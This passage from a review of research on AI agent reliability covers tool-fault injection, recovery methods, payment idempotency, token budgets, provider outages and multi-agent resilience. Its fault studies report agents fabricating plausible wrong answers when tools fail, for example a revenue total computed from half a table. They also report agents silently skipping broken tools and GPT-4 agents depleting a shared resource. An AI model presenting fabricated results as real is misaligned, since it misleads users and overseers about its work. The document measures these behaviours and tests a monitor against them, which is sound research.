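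These are shares of reported problems, not of all the faults agents encounter. Few people file a bug report about an error that disappeared on the second try, so transient faults probably make up much more than 0.75% of all faults.

### What the fault ratio measures

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 web-research and file-handling tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 simulated customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times and calculated twelve metrics in four groups.

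| Group | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar actions, a similar order of actions and similar resource use |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains after tool faults, changes to tool interfaces and rewording of the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a combined score for both |
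| Safety | How often the agent obeys its constraints, and how severe its violations are |

The fault metric compares accuracy with and without injected faults:

*R*fault = min(*Acc*fault / *Acc*₀, 1)

*Acc*₀ is normal accuracy and *Acc*fault is accuracy with faults. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 72/80 = 0.90. A weak agent that stays at 40% scores 1, although it completes far fewer tasks with or without faults. The ratio measures sensitivity to faults, so it needs to appear beside the accuracy figures. Unlike Or's MTTR-A, it doesn't measure recovery time, so an agent that retries within a second scores the same as one that finishes an hour later, provided both complete the task.

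The ratio also depends on how many faults an agent meets. Suppose each tool call has a 20% chance of a fault, and a run goes wrong only if the agent fails to recover. If every task takes one call, a ratio of 0.90 means the agent recovers from half the faults, because 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. If every task takes three calls, about 51% of runs meet no fault (0.8³), and the agent has to recover in about 80% of the others to get the same 0.90.

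When Rabanser and colleagues injected faults with a probability of 20%, most models scored near the maximum. Many models had more trouble with reworded instructions than with broken tools. The researchers caution that the injected faults represent only part of what agents face in practice.

The paper's main finding is that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, even as accuracy rose substantially. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. This doesn't show that agents failed to get better at handling faults, because the fault ratio was already near its ceiling and makes up only one ninth of the overall reliability score. A drop in that ratio from 1 to 0.7 would lower the overall score by only about 0.03.

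Inconsistency was a bigger problem, because agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. For a task with success rate *p*, the outcome consistency score is (2*p* − 1)². The score measures only how repeatable the outcome is, so an agent that fails all five runs scores 1, the same as one that succeeds in all five. An agent that succeeds in four of the five scores 0.36.

### Brief errors and lasting ones

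Gupta counted recoveries in 20 tasks covering scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. A program checked whether the agent had reached the required final state in each task, such as a confirmed booking in the right name. The test covered two models from 2024, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, and two agent designs. A ReAct agent alternates between reasoning and acting, and a Reflexion agent also reviews its failures before trying again.

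When roughly 15–20% of tool calls had faults, the ReAct agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%) and needed 1.2 extra calls per fault. The Reflexion agents recovered from 35 of 52 (67%) and needed 1.8. Gupta concludes that simpler designs are more robust, but each design faced only about 50 faults, so the gap could be due to chance.

The comparison of fault types is even less certain. Agents succeeded in 79 of 80 runs with timeouts, 78 of 80 with partial replies, 77 of 80 with a mixture and 75 of 80 with rate limits. Rate limits caused only two more failures than the mixture, though Gupta names them as the most damaging fault. It is more certain that agents handled all these faults well. A retry can clear each of the three individual types in Gupta's scheme.

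Agents performed much worse in a test with permanent faults. Iannillo and colleagues injected faults in the proportions they had found in the bug reports. They tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download, in three agent frameworks. Each combination attempted 25 tasks three times, giving 450 runs with faults and 450 comparable runs without. A separate model graded the results, and the average task-completion score was 8.08 out of 10 without faults and 3.23 with them. The ratio of the two scores, 0.40, is far below the near-perfect fault ratios that Rabanser and colleagues reported.

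The two studies differ in their models, tasks and scoring, but the duration of the faults probably explains much of the gap between their results. If each retry independently has a 50% chance of working, at least one of three will work 87.5% of the time, but no number of retries will overcome a permanent fault. Only nine of the 1,905 faults in the MCP test were transient or intermittent, so it provides almost no evidence about brief faults. The MCP paper describes its fault mixture as a stress test, since bug reports overrepresent lasting problems.

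Agents finished 95–100% of runs without faults and 88–97% of runs with them, depending on the model and framework. But even among runs that finished under both conditions, the average score fell by 57%, so a monitor that detected only crashes and timeouts would have missed most of the damage.

Some agents avoided the faults by not using the tools. In one run, the agent converted every unit from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for its choice of tools. About 12% of the runs in the fault condition encountered no faults, and excluding them increases the average drop in score from 60% to 67%. Scores fell most on tasks that needed current information. They fell by 97% on a task about current trends in games, but by 19% on unit conversion, which a model can often do without a tool.

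### Plausible wrong replies

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) varied how long a fault lasted and whether it was visible. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. Nine models attempted each task without faults and with four kinds of fault. A visible fault returned an error, while a hidden one returned a well-formed reply with wrong content, such as a negative stock count. Transient faults affected only the first call to a tool, and permanent faults affected every call.

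The researchers counted a recovery if the agent retried successfully, found another route, or stopped when no route existed. The table gives average recovery rates for agents whose instructions warned that tools might fail. The rates for wrong replies are derived from the average gaps reported in the paper.

| | Transient fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Visible error | 81% | 38% |
| Plausible wrong reply | 28% | 18% |

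Agents recovered less often when a tool temporarily returned a wrong reply than when it failed permanently with a visible error, even though calling the tool again would have corrected the wrong reply. An agent that hasn't noticed a problem has no reason to repeat the call.

Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when nothing failed, 49% with transient visible errors and 6% with permanent wrong replies. The warning raised the last two figures to 75.5% and 25%. Dividing these rates by the normal 77% gives fault ratios from 0.98, for transient visible errors with the warning, to 0.08, for permanent wrong replies without it. A single fault ratio for a model therefore means little unless the tester also reports the faults and the instructions.

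Zhu and colleagues also measured the cost of recovery. For a successful run, it is

1 − *c*\* / *c*

where *c* is the number of tool calls from the first faulty reply to the end of the task, and *c*\* is the minimum possible. An invoice agent that needs four calls but makes eight has a cost of 0.5. A failed run always costs 1, even if the agent gave up immediately. The average cost for permanent wrong replies was above 0.7, but that partly reflects how often agents failed, so it doesn't measure wasted calls alone.

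GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the top two places in the overall ranking, but they had helped write the tasks, which may have favoured them. All nine models did worse with hidden faults than with visible ones, though.

How an agent fails also matters to its users. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) separated honest failures, in which the agent gave no result or reported that the data was unavailable, from fabrications, in which it asserted a wrong or unsupported answer. They tested four agents on 30 tasks with real files and databases, in 2,100 runs with nine kinds of fault. Depending on the agent, 19–68% of runs ended correctly and 6–26% ended in fabrication.

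When a tool returned only part of the data, agents fabricated an answer in 38% of runs. When the operating system denied access to a file, they fabricated one in 15% of runs and admitted failure in 78%. One agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000, although the true figure was $48,750. Gupta's agents had coped well with partial replies, but they could recover the missing data by retrying. In this study, repeating the call returned damaged data again, so the agent needed to find another source.

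Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor that advised the agent during the task, compared its final answer with the tools' output, and recalculated totals. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. An early version, which only asked a model whether an answer was fabricated, rejected 118 answers, of which 46 were wrong and 39 were correct.

Some of the improvement may have come from the advice, because the monitor used a stronger model than any of the agents. The checks can also miss errors caused by incomplete data. The $32,000 total would probably pass a recalculation, since it is the correct sum of the rows the agent received. The monitor would need outside information, such as the number of rows in the full table, to catch that error.

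Another approach is to add a warning to the tool's reply. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites an experiment in which the warning included the property that the result violated and the tools the agent could use to recover. Success on ToolMaze rose from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models.

### Do larger models cope better?

Larger models probably recover from more faults, but there is little evidence that they keep a larger share of their normal performance. The clearest example of higher recovery comes from Kaynar and colleagues, who tested two sizes of Llama 3.1. The model with 70 billion parameters finished 33% of faulted runs correctly, compared with 19% for the model with 8 billion. The larger model may simply have been better at the tasks, so it might have done better even without faults.

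Zhu and colleagues compared six open-weight models of different sizes. A tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points in task success under normal conditions, but only 4.9 points in the recovery rate. Six models from different developers are a small sample, and they differ in training as well as size.

The MCP study's data are too imprecise to establish the claim in its subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance." In a comparison of models with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, the larger one retained about the same share of its normal score. The estimated difference was −0.009, but the 95% confidence interval, from −0.39 to 0.37, is too wide to rule out a substantial advantage for either model.

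When faults occurred, the larger model completed 91.1% of its runs, compared with 95.6% for the smaller model, but about half of that gap was also present without faults. The larger model also encountered more faults per run, 4.6 compared with 3.9. When it finished a run, its answers scored slightly higher than the smaller model's.

Rabanser and colleagues found that robustness generally improved with model size. However, their robustness score also covers reworded instructions and changed interfaces, and most models already scored near the maximum for handling faults.

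The choice of harness may matter as much as the choice of model. In the MCP study, agents built with the LangChain framework lost less of their score than agents built with the other two frameworks. Iannillo and colleagues consider this result only suggestive, because the statistical evidence was weak and agents in one of the other frameworks encountered almost four times as many faults per run.

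### Retry, fallback, checkpoint or new plan

In *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), agents first responded to a failed tool call by trying the same tool again in 44–76% of cases, depending on the model. The paper identifies diagnosis as the main bottleneck in recovery, because no single response works for every fault.

The four common responses restore different things.

| Method | What it restores | What it costs | What it leaves unsolved |
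|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | One failed call | Waiting time and repeated calls | Permanent faults |
| Fallback | The tool's function, from another source | Maintaining a second source, whose data may be older | Faults that affect both sources |
| Checkpoint | Progress up to the last save | Regular saving and repeating any work since then | The broken tool, and errors already in the saved state |
| Replanning | A workable route to the goal | More model calls and perhaps repeated work | Tasks with no other route, and faults nobody has noticed |

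Some ways of recovering can use many more tokens than others. In the earlier example, the invoice agent makes six model calls, which read 4,000 tokens, then 5,000, and so on up to 9,000. Suppose a database request fails after the fifth call, when the model has read 30,000 tokens. If the harness repeats the request itself, the model reads nothing extra. If the model has to read the error message and choose to retry, it reads about 10,000 extra tokens. If the harness crashes and resumes from a checkpoint just before the fifth call, the model rereads 8,000. If the agent starts over, the model reads another 30,000, plus any tokens needed to make a new plan.

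A self-healing orchestrator is a control program that detects a failure, infers its probable cause, chooses a remedy and checks whether it worked. It might retry after a timeout, refetch outdated data or correct a badly formed request. Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, tested one on 100 simulated tasks. The last column below comes from a separate test with faults at 20% or 40% of eligible steps.

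| Method | Tasks completed | Calls per task | Completed with one recovery attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow without recovery | 70.1% | 1.61 | Not tested |
| Retry | 94.5% | 2.24 | 85.3% |
| Full replanning | 93.8% | 3.63 | 88.2% |
| Self-healing orchestrator | 98.8% | 3.25 | 94.0% |

Retrying worked about as well as full replanning and used far fewer calls. The orchestrator did better than both, especially with only one attempt. With two attempts, most of that gap closed, and retrying completed 93.8% of tasks compared with the orchestrator's 97.8%.

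Most of the orchestrator's additional calls came from checking each result. When errors were visible, removing this check reduced calls from 3.30 to 2.30 per task without lowering the success rate. When tools returned plausible but wrong replies, 17.6% of completed tasks ended in an undetected error without the check, compared with none when it was active. A company could therefore reserve the check for tools whose errors are hard to see or expensive to correct.

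These results show that matching the remedy to the fault can help, but they probably overstate the benefit in real use. The main experiment had no live model, and Babu and Agrawal designed both the faults and the remedies. A real service can fail in ways they didn't include. In a small test with a live model, retrying, replanning and self-healing all completed every task, so the test couldn't distinguish between them. The researchers did not test checkpoints as a separate method.

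### When a payment succeeds but the confirmation is lost

None of the four methods reliably settles whether an interrupted action took effect. Suppose the invoice agent orders a payment of $1,310 for invoice 1047:

1. The harness sends the request to the payment service.
2. The service transfers the money and sends a confirmation.
3. A network fault destroys the confirmation.
4. After 30 seconds without a reply, the harness records a timeout.

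The harness would record the same timeout if the request had never reached the service. As with the crash described earlier, a wrong guess about whether the payment went through could mean paying twice or not at all. If the harness marks the payment as failed, the company's books will show the invoice as unpaid even though the money has gone.

Retrying a payment is safe if the payment is idempotent, which means that repeating the request has no further effect. The permanent identifier that Jarmak recommends, here a key such as "invoice-1047", makes the payment idempotent only if the service stores the key and returns the original result when the key is sent again.

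The harness should create the key from the invoice number, because a model may write its request differently the second time. The service should also reject a second request that has the same key but different details, such as a changed amount of $4,310.

Even a perfect key doesn't show the company what happened to a payment. Suppose the harness crashes after step 2 and has no record of the request. The payment has gone through, but nothing prompts the harness to check on it. If the next run treats the invoice as new and creates a different key, the service will pay again.

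The harness therefore needs to save a durable record of the request before sending it, and to be able to compare that record with the service's own, which is called reconciliation. If the service's record shows the payment, the harness marks the invoice as paid. If it shows no payment, the harness can resend the request, using the same key in case the first request is still on its way. If the harness can't get an answer from the service, a person has to check.

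*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested these safeguards separately by replaying 96 recorded model responses through different versions of a harness and injecting crashes and lost replies. A separate log recorded what happened in the target system, a simulated database of alerts, support tickets and cases.

When replies were lost or late, each of three simpler harnesses repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials. The full version, which used keys, a durable record and reconciliation, never did. In the other 34 trials, the simpler harnesses also sent a second request to move a case from one state to another, but the target rejected it because the case was no longer in the original state. A payment service could use the same protection by accepting a payment only if the invoice is still unpaid.

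Preventing duplicates and determining an action's outcome require different safeguards. Switching off reconciliation alone produced no duplicates, but the harness could not determine the outcome in any of the 100 trials on Linux. When the durable record and related safeguards were removed, all 170 relevant trials included an action that the target carried out but the harness never recorded as finished. The harness also recovered in only 200 of 300 trials, compared with all 300 for the full version.

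The full version ran at about one seventh of the speed of the simplest one. On the slower of the two test machines, its rate fell from about 21 actions a second to three. That would still be fast enough for an agent that pays 100 invoices an hour, but it could be too slow for a busy trading system. The full version also marked an action as complete only if it could save evidence of the result. When Xu caused faults in saving that evidence, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved.

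The study ran thousands of trials on only 24 distinct cases, so the trials were not all independent tests. Xu built both the harness and the target, and did not test a real payment service. A company that wants the same protection needs to confirm how long its payment service stores a key and whether the harness can look up a payment by that key.

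## What happens when compute, budgets or shared resources run short?

An agent can run short of resources even when every tool works. The effect depends on whether the shortage is permanent, temporary or total.

| Shortage | In the invoice agent | What a test can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting limit | The agent gets 1.95 million tokens an hour all year instead of 3.9 million | How much useful work fits within the limit |
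| Sudden cut | The allowance falls to 1.95 million at ten o'clock and returns to 3.9 million at two | How quickly the agent adjusts, and whether it goes back to its normal procedure |
| Complete loss | The provider refuses every call for an hour | Whether unfinished work survives, and whether the agent has a substitute |

Experiments with fixed budgets cover lasting limits. Evidence about sudden cuts comes mainly from providers' reports on their own outages.

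### The shape of a budget curve

A budget-performance curve plots how well an agent performs against how much it may spend. An agent degrades gracefully if its performance falls gradually as the budget shrinks, and collapses if a small further cut removes most of its performance.

The shape depends partly on how the harness organises the work. In the earlier example, each invoice takes six model calls and 39,000 tokens, so 100 invoices take 3.9 million. Imagine three versions of the agent:

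- The **sequential** version finishes each invoice before it starts the next.
- The **parallel** version takes all 100 invoices through the first call, then all 100 through the second, and so on.
- The **flexible** version switches some invoices to a shorter procedure, which takes 15,000 tokens but gets one invoice in ten wrong.

If the full procedure never makes a mistake, the versions pay this many of the 100 invoices correctly:

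| Share of the normal token budget | Sequential | Parallel | Flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 75% | 75 | 0 | 96 |
| 50% | 50 | 0 | 92 |
| 25% | 25 | 0 | 59 |

With half the budget, the parallel version uses 1.5 million tokens on the first three calls for every invoice and runs out during the fourth, so it finishes none of the 100 invoices. The flexible version has the best curve of correct results, but at half the budget it also makes about eight wrong payments. A company might prefer the sequential version's 50 late payments to those errors, so the curve of correct results needs one for wrong results too.

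### Search agents at several budgets

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web and opening pages, with a separate limit on calls to each tool. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts.

| Calls allowed per tool | Agent sees its remaining budget | Correct answers | Average searches | Average pages opened | Cost per question |
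|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9 cents |
| 30 | No | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0 cents |
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 cents |

The agent kept 82% of its original accuracy after its search allowance fell by 90%, from 100 to 10. It had averaged only 14 searches under the full allowance, so most of the cut removed searches it wasn't using, and the number it made fell by 45%. Plotting accuracy against the allowance therefore makes the degradation look more graceful than plotting it against the number of searches made.

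The small differences may also be due to chance. The 12.6% figure varied by about 1.2 points across three runs. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points when the limit increased from 30 to 100, even though the agent made almost the same number of searches.

*EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) is a set of 304 tasks with priced tools. It avoids the problem of unused allowance by setting the tight budget below the known cost of a more expensive "escalation" route and the medium and loose budgets above it. An agent that takes the budget into account should then choose differently at different budget levels.

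The last row of the table shows the effect of Budget Tracker, a small addition that gives the agent a count of calls used and remaining after every tool reply. With the tracker, the agent did about as well at a limit of ten calls per tool as it did without the tracker at a limit of 100. Much of the drop in accuracy under the tighter limit may therefore have occurred because the agent lacked information about the limit. The tracker also raised accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6% at the limit of 100, because agents without it often gave up with most of their calls unused.

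More resources don't always improve the result. Fang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents*, limited both tool calls and output tokens, and counted any answer that exceeded either limit as a failure. Their control program estimated the value of each possible action per unit of remaining budget. It then chose whether to search, split the question into parts or answer. On Bamboogle, a set of questions that require combining several facts, it achieved these scores on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer that runs from 0 to 1:

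| Tool calls allowed | Output tokens allowed | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.463 |
| 1 | 200 | 0.491 |
| 2 | 300 | 0.605 |
| 3 | 500 | 0.558 |

The researchers suggest that a larger budget can lead to redundant searches and a less reliable final answer. The peak may be partly noise, because another test in the same paper gives about 0.56 for the full method with two calls and 300 tokens, possibly with a different model or sample. If the peak is real, the highest budget is a poor baseline, because the agent would appear to keep 108% of its performance after a cut to two calls.

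Fang and colleagues also removed the part of the controller that adjusts for the remaining budget. With Qwen3-32B limited to two calls and 300 tokens, F1 fell from 0.56 to 0.40 on Bamboogle and from 0.63 to 0.43 on another benchmark. Like the Budget Tracker result, this suggests that an agent performs better under a limit when its choices depend on how much of its budget is left.

People can also blame a budget for failures it did not cause. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had to turn a model's abilities into reusable programs that take little compute to run, within a limit of 5 million tokens. The harness stopped 21 of 60 runs at the limit. When the researchers repeated those 21 runs without the cutoff, some agents improved substantially, but most still fell short of what the underlying model could do directly. Some agents had delivered poor programs without running out of tokens.

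### Enforcing a limit

A model that is told its budget may still exceed it. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), most models made fewer tool calls as the price per call rose, but they systematically made more than their budget allowed. *AllocBench* (2026) found that leading models could divide a budget sensibly in an abstract exercise, but not when they had to decide whether building a reusable tool was worth part of the budget.

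The harness therefore has to enforce the limit, and the timing of its checks matters. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 incidents of agents overrunning their budgets, points out that if a program can measure how much of the budget a call uses only after making it, the program can refuse the next call but not that one.

Suppose the invoice agent is limited to 35,000 tokens per invoice. After five calls it has used 30,000, and the sixth needs 9,000. A harness that checks the limit only after each call allows the sixth and ends up 4,000 tokens over, while one that checks beforehand stays within the limit but has used 30,000 tokens and left the invoice unpaid. To avoid both outcomes, the harness would have to estimate how many tokens the whole invoice needs before starting it.

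### Why these curves do not show recovery

Liu et al. and Fang et al. fixed the budget before each run. Every point on their curves comes from separate runs, so the curves don't show what happens when a resource disappears or comes back during a run.

An agent that knows from the start that it has ten calls can plan for ten. If it starts with 100 and the limit drops to ten after its ninth call, it has one call left and perhaps an unfinished plan that needed 30 calls. Its result could be much worse than the fixed-budget curve shows for ten calls.

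The curve also doesn't show what happens when the resource returns. Suppose the flexible invoice agent loses half its budget at ten o'clock and gets it back at two. One version returns to the full procedure at once. Another keeps using the short procedure for every invoice because nobody resets a switch, and still gets one invoice in ten wrong. The two versions could have identical budget curves. To tell them apart, a tester would have to change the budget during a run and keep measuring after restoring it. The uncapped runs in *Agent in a Bottle* don't test this, because they started over instead of resuming from the point where the tokens ran out.

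### OpenAI's outage of June 2025

On the night of June 9, 2025, a routine update restarted a network program on many of the GPU servers that run OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's write-up, the restart conflicted with another networking program and removed the servers' network routes. The company's services could no longer reach those servers, which left them short of compute.

Automatic alerts went off immediately, at 11:36 p.m. Pacific time, and OpenAI posted its first public notice in the same minute, according to its status log (OpenAI, 2025). It did not announce there that engineers had found the root cause until 5:35 a.m., about six hours later. The engineers may have known earlier, since they had begun reinstalling the software on affected machines at 2 a.m.

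| Pacific time | Time since the start | State of the service |
|---|---|---|
| 1:45 a.m. | 2 h 9 min | About 5% of requests failing |
| 2:00 to 8:00 a.m. | 2 h 24 min to 8 h 24 min | Errors peak at about 35% in ChatGPT and 25% in the API, the interface that agents use |
| 9:40 a.m. | 10 h 4 min | All major API models working |
| 12:30 p.m. | 12 h 54 min | API fully recovered |
| 2:32 p.m. | 14 h 56 min | ChatGPT's voice mode still producing more errors than usual |
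| 3:00 p.m. | 15 h 24 min | All services restored |

The recovery time was therefore about 10, 13 or 15 hours, depending on which service a customer needed. OpenAI said recovery took longer because it had no emergency tool for quickly restoring the servers' network connections. It has since switched off automatic daily updates on these machines and planned regular recovery drills. Measurements by ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, were consistent with the stated cause, although outside measurements can't confirm what happened inside the servers.

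The write-up gives peak error rates but not the full performance curve, so outsiders cannot calculate the total loss. If the API's error rate had stayed at its 25% peak throughout the six worst hours, the loss would have been 150 percent-hours. The actual loss in those hours was probably lower.

A 25% error rate can make an agent fail most of its tasks, because each task needs several successful calls in a row. If calls fail independently and each invoice takes six, the agent completes only 18% of invoices without retries (0.75⁶). Allowing up to three attempts per call raises this to 91%. In a real outage, failures tend to cluster, so retries would probably help less.

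### Recovery that adds to the load

Retries also increase the load on the provider. If a quarter of all requests fail and every customer keeps trying until each request succeeds, the provider receives a third more requests than usual (1/0.75 = 1.33) while it has less capacity to answer them.

OpenAI (2026) reported that successful ChatGPT conversation requests fell by about 35% on February 12 after a faulty software release, and that retries temporarily raised traffic. The service still recovered within 20 minutes as correctly configured servers came online.

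On April 20, a brief disruption overloaded the system that authorises ChatGPT requests, which had too little spare capacity. OpenAI (2026) found that retries, caching and routing had amplified the overload and prevented the service from recovering gracefully. As with the invoice queue that grows once it passes a certain length, the response to the disruption created enough extra work to keep the system overloaded. Engineers had to reduce the load and move traffic elsewhere, and full recovery took about an hour and 40 minutes.

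A safeguard can also cause a second shortage. During an outage on July 23, service first recovered by 11:16 a.m., three and a half hours after the trouble began. According to OpenAI (2026), an infrastructure provider's automatic defences against floods of hostile traffic then began to drop legitimate requests. Service fully recovered at about 2:26 p.m., so a measurement that stopped at the first recovery would have missed almost half of the outage.

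Agents may also mistake a provider's fault for a shortage in their own allowance. On June 2, a failure in the system that supports rate limits caused 429 errors in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the system had wrongly treated the requests as rate-limited. Buying a larger allowance would not have fixed the errors.

Errors in an AI service sometimes result from too little capacity. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2026) attributes 86 minutes of errors and slow replies on January 21 to too little compute to meet demand, which the company fixed by adding more. Customers had also seen errors a week earlier, but according to Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5* (2026), a software release had reduced the company's serving capacity. Anthropic undid the release, and service took about four hours in all to return to normal.

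### Agents that share a resource

When several agents draw on one resource, an agent that does well for itself can create a shortage for the rest. In *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024) studied how such groups cope with shocks. They defined cooperative resilience as the ability of a group of people, machines or both to "anticipate, prepare for, resist, recover from, and transform" when an event threatens the members' joint welfare.

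Their test was a simulated orchard called Commons Harvest. Each agent tries to eat as many apples as possible. Apples grow back at a rate that depends on how many remain on the tree, and a tree disappears for good if somebody takes its last apple. The researchers compared each group's performance after a shock with its performance in undisturbed games, using this score:

*J* = (*t*i + *F* Δ*t*f + *G* Δ*t*r) / (*t*i + Δ*t*f + Δ*t*r)

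- *t*i is the time of the shock.
- Δ*t*f is the length of the decline, from the shock to the lowest point of performance.
- Δ*t*r is the length of the recovery phase, from the lowest point to the time when the group should have stabilised. The group need not have recovered fully by then.
- *F* is the failure profile: the area under the actual performance curve during the decline, divided by the area under the undisturbed curve for the same period.
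- *G* is the recovery profile, which is the same ratio for the recovery phase.

A score of 1 means performance matched the undisturbed level. The researchers calculated *J* separately for apples, trees, equality of consumption and hunger, then combined the four with a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to low values. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an ordinary average of 0.75 but a harmonic mean of 0.6, so a group can't easily offset a low score for hunger with a high score for trees.

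The study compared GPT-4 agents with agents that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. The trained agents generally scored higher when apples suddenly vanished. The GPT-4 agents scored higher when two greedy bots joined the game for a while, and their harvesting moved back towards its normal pattern after the bots left. Each curve was an average of only five games.

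### The same response, a different score

The score depends on when the shock happens, even if the group responds in exactly the same way. Suppose *F* = 0.5, *G* = 0.8, the decline lasts 10 steps and the recovery phase lasts 20. For a shock at step 10,

*J* = (10 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.8 × 20) / (10 + 10 + 20) = 31/40 = 0.775

For the same shock at step 100,

*J* = (100 + 5 + 16) / (100 + 10 + 20) = 121/130 = 0.931

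The formula counts the whole period before the shock as perfect performance, and this period weighs more in the average the later the shock comes. Without *t*i in the numerator and denominator, the score would be 21/30 = 0.70 in both cases. Including the earlier period makes sense for a summary of the whole game, but it distorts a measure of how the group handled the shock.

If a shock hits two groups at the same time and measurement ends at the same time for both, the group that responds better still scores higher, but the gap between them shrinks. For example, if the shock comes at step 100, responses that score 0.60 and 0.80 over the 30 steps after it score 0.908 and 0.954 over the whole run.

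The method for combining successive shocks can magnify the problem. For two shocks with scores *J*₁ and *J*₂, the combined score is

[(*J*₁ + *J*₂) / 2] × [1 + (*J*₂ − *J*₁)]

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The second bracket rewards a group that improves from one shock to the next. In the experiments with two shocks, trained agents met them at steps 50 and 250. If the clock runs from the start of the game, the identical response described above scores 0.888 the first time and 0.968 the second. The combined result is 1.002, which the method reduces to 1. A group that performed 30% below normal after both shocks and learned nothing would get a perfect score. Restarting the clock for each shock, at the same interval before it, would remove the effect.

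One of the study's more surprising results is that, with mild shocks, the trained agents scored higher after three shocks than after two. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that the group had become more tolerant, but the timing of the third shock, at step 400, could also have produced some of the increase.

### People and GPT-4 agents in the orchard

*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents in an apple-harvesting game. A bot harvested greedily throughout every game. Each group played nine scenarios in a fixed order, with one, two or three shocks per scenario. In a shock, each apple had a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of vanishing, depending on the scenario, unless it was the last on its tree. People controlled their agents by keyboard, while the GPT-4 agents received written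 descriptions of their surroundings and kept memories from one scenario to the next.

Both kinds of group played with and without communication. People could send short voice messages, and the GPT-4 agents could send up to 50 words at a time.

| Group | Without communication | With communication |
|---|---|---|
| People | High and stable scores | Slightly higher scores |
| GPT-4 agents | Scores fell sharply as shocks became more severe | Higher scores, but still below people's and low in the most severe scenarios |

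The GPT-4 groups tended to eat every apple before the game ended at step 250. Equality and the pace of eating were similar in the human and GPT-4 groups, so the researchers suggest that people did better by leaving the last apple on each tree. In a longer game of 1,000 steps with slower regrowth, groups of people who could communicate scored above 0.79 in all nine scenarios, and about 60% of the trees survived. The GPT-4 agents did not play the longer game because they had exhausted the orchard in the short one.

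The samples were small, with only five games per group for the baseline. The fixed order also makes it hard to separate the effect of harsher shocks from the effect of practice. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its failure is weak evidence about current models. The researchers suggest that the problem may extend to other language-model agents that use planning, reflection and memory, but they tested only one such agent.

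### Own baseline or shared baseline

The 2024 study compared each group with its own undisturbed games, while the 2025 study used one baseline for all four groups. For each measure, the researchers took the median over time of each group's average curve, then used the median of those four numbers as the baseline.

The choice of baseline can reverse a ranking. Suppose four groups normally keep 40, 36, 14 and 10 apples in the orchard, which gives a shared baseline of 25, their average. After a shock, the group that normally keeps 40 averages 32, and the group that normally keeps 10 averages 9. The second group ranks higher when each is compared with its own normal level, because it lost 10% and the first lost 20%, but the first ranks higher when both are compared with the shared baseline.

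| Normal number of apples | After the shock | Score against own baseline | Score against shared baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 32 | 0.80 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.36 |

The group with 10 apples kept more of what it normally had, while the group with 40 still had a much healthier orchard. A shared baseline helps in choosing which group should run an orchard, but it measures everyday skill and resilience together. Some of the human advantage in the 2025 study may therefore come from managing the apples better even when nothing goes wrong.

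The baseline also depends on which groups are compared. If a fifth group that normally keeps 12 apples joined the comparison, the median would drop from 25 to 14. The first group's score would rise from 1.28 to 2.29, even though its behaviour had not changed.

The 2025 scores are also hard to reproduce from the printed formula. The paper defines the failure and recovery profiles as integrals of actual performance divided by baseline performance, but it doesn't divide those integrals by the length of each phase. The score then multiplies them by those lengths, so length counts twice. In the earlier example with a shock at step 10, the profiles would be 5 and 16 instead of 0.5 and 0.8, and the score would be 9.5 instead of 0.775. Even a group that the shock did not affect would score 12.75 instead of 1, which the paper gives as the baseline. The researchers probably included the division in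 their calculations and left it out of the printed formula, since the scores they discuss are on the normal scale.

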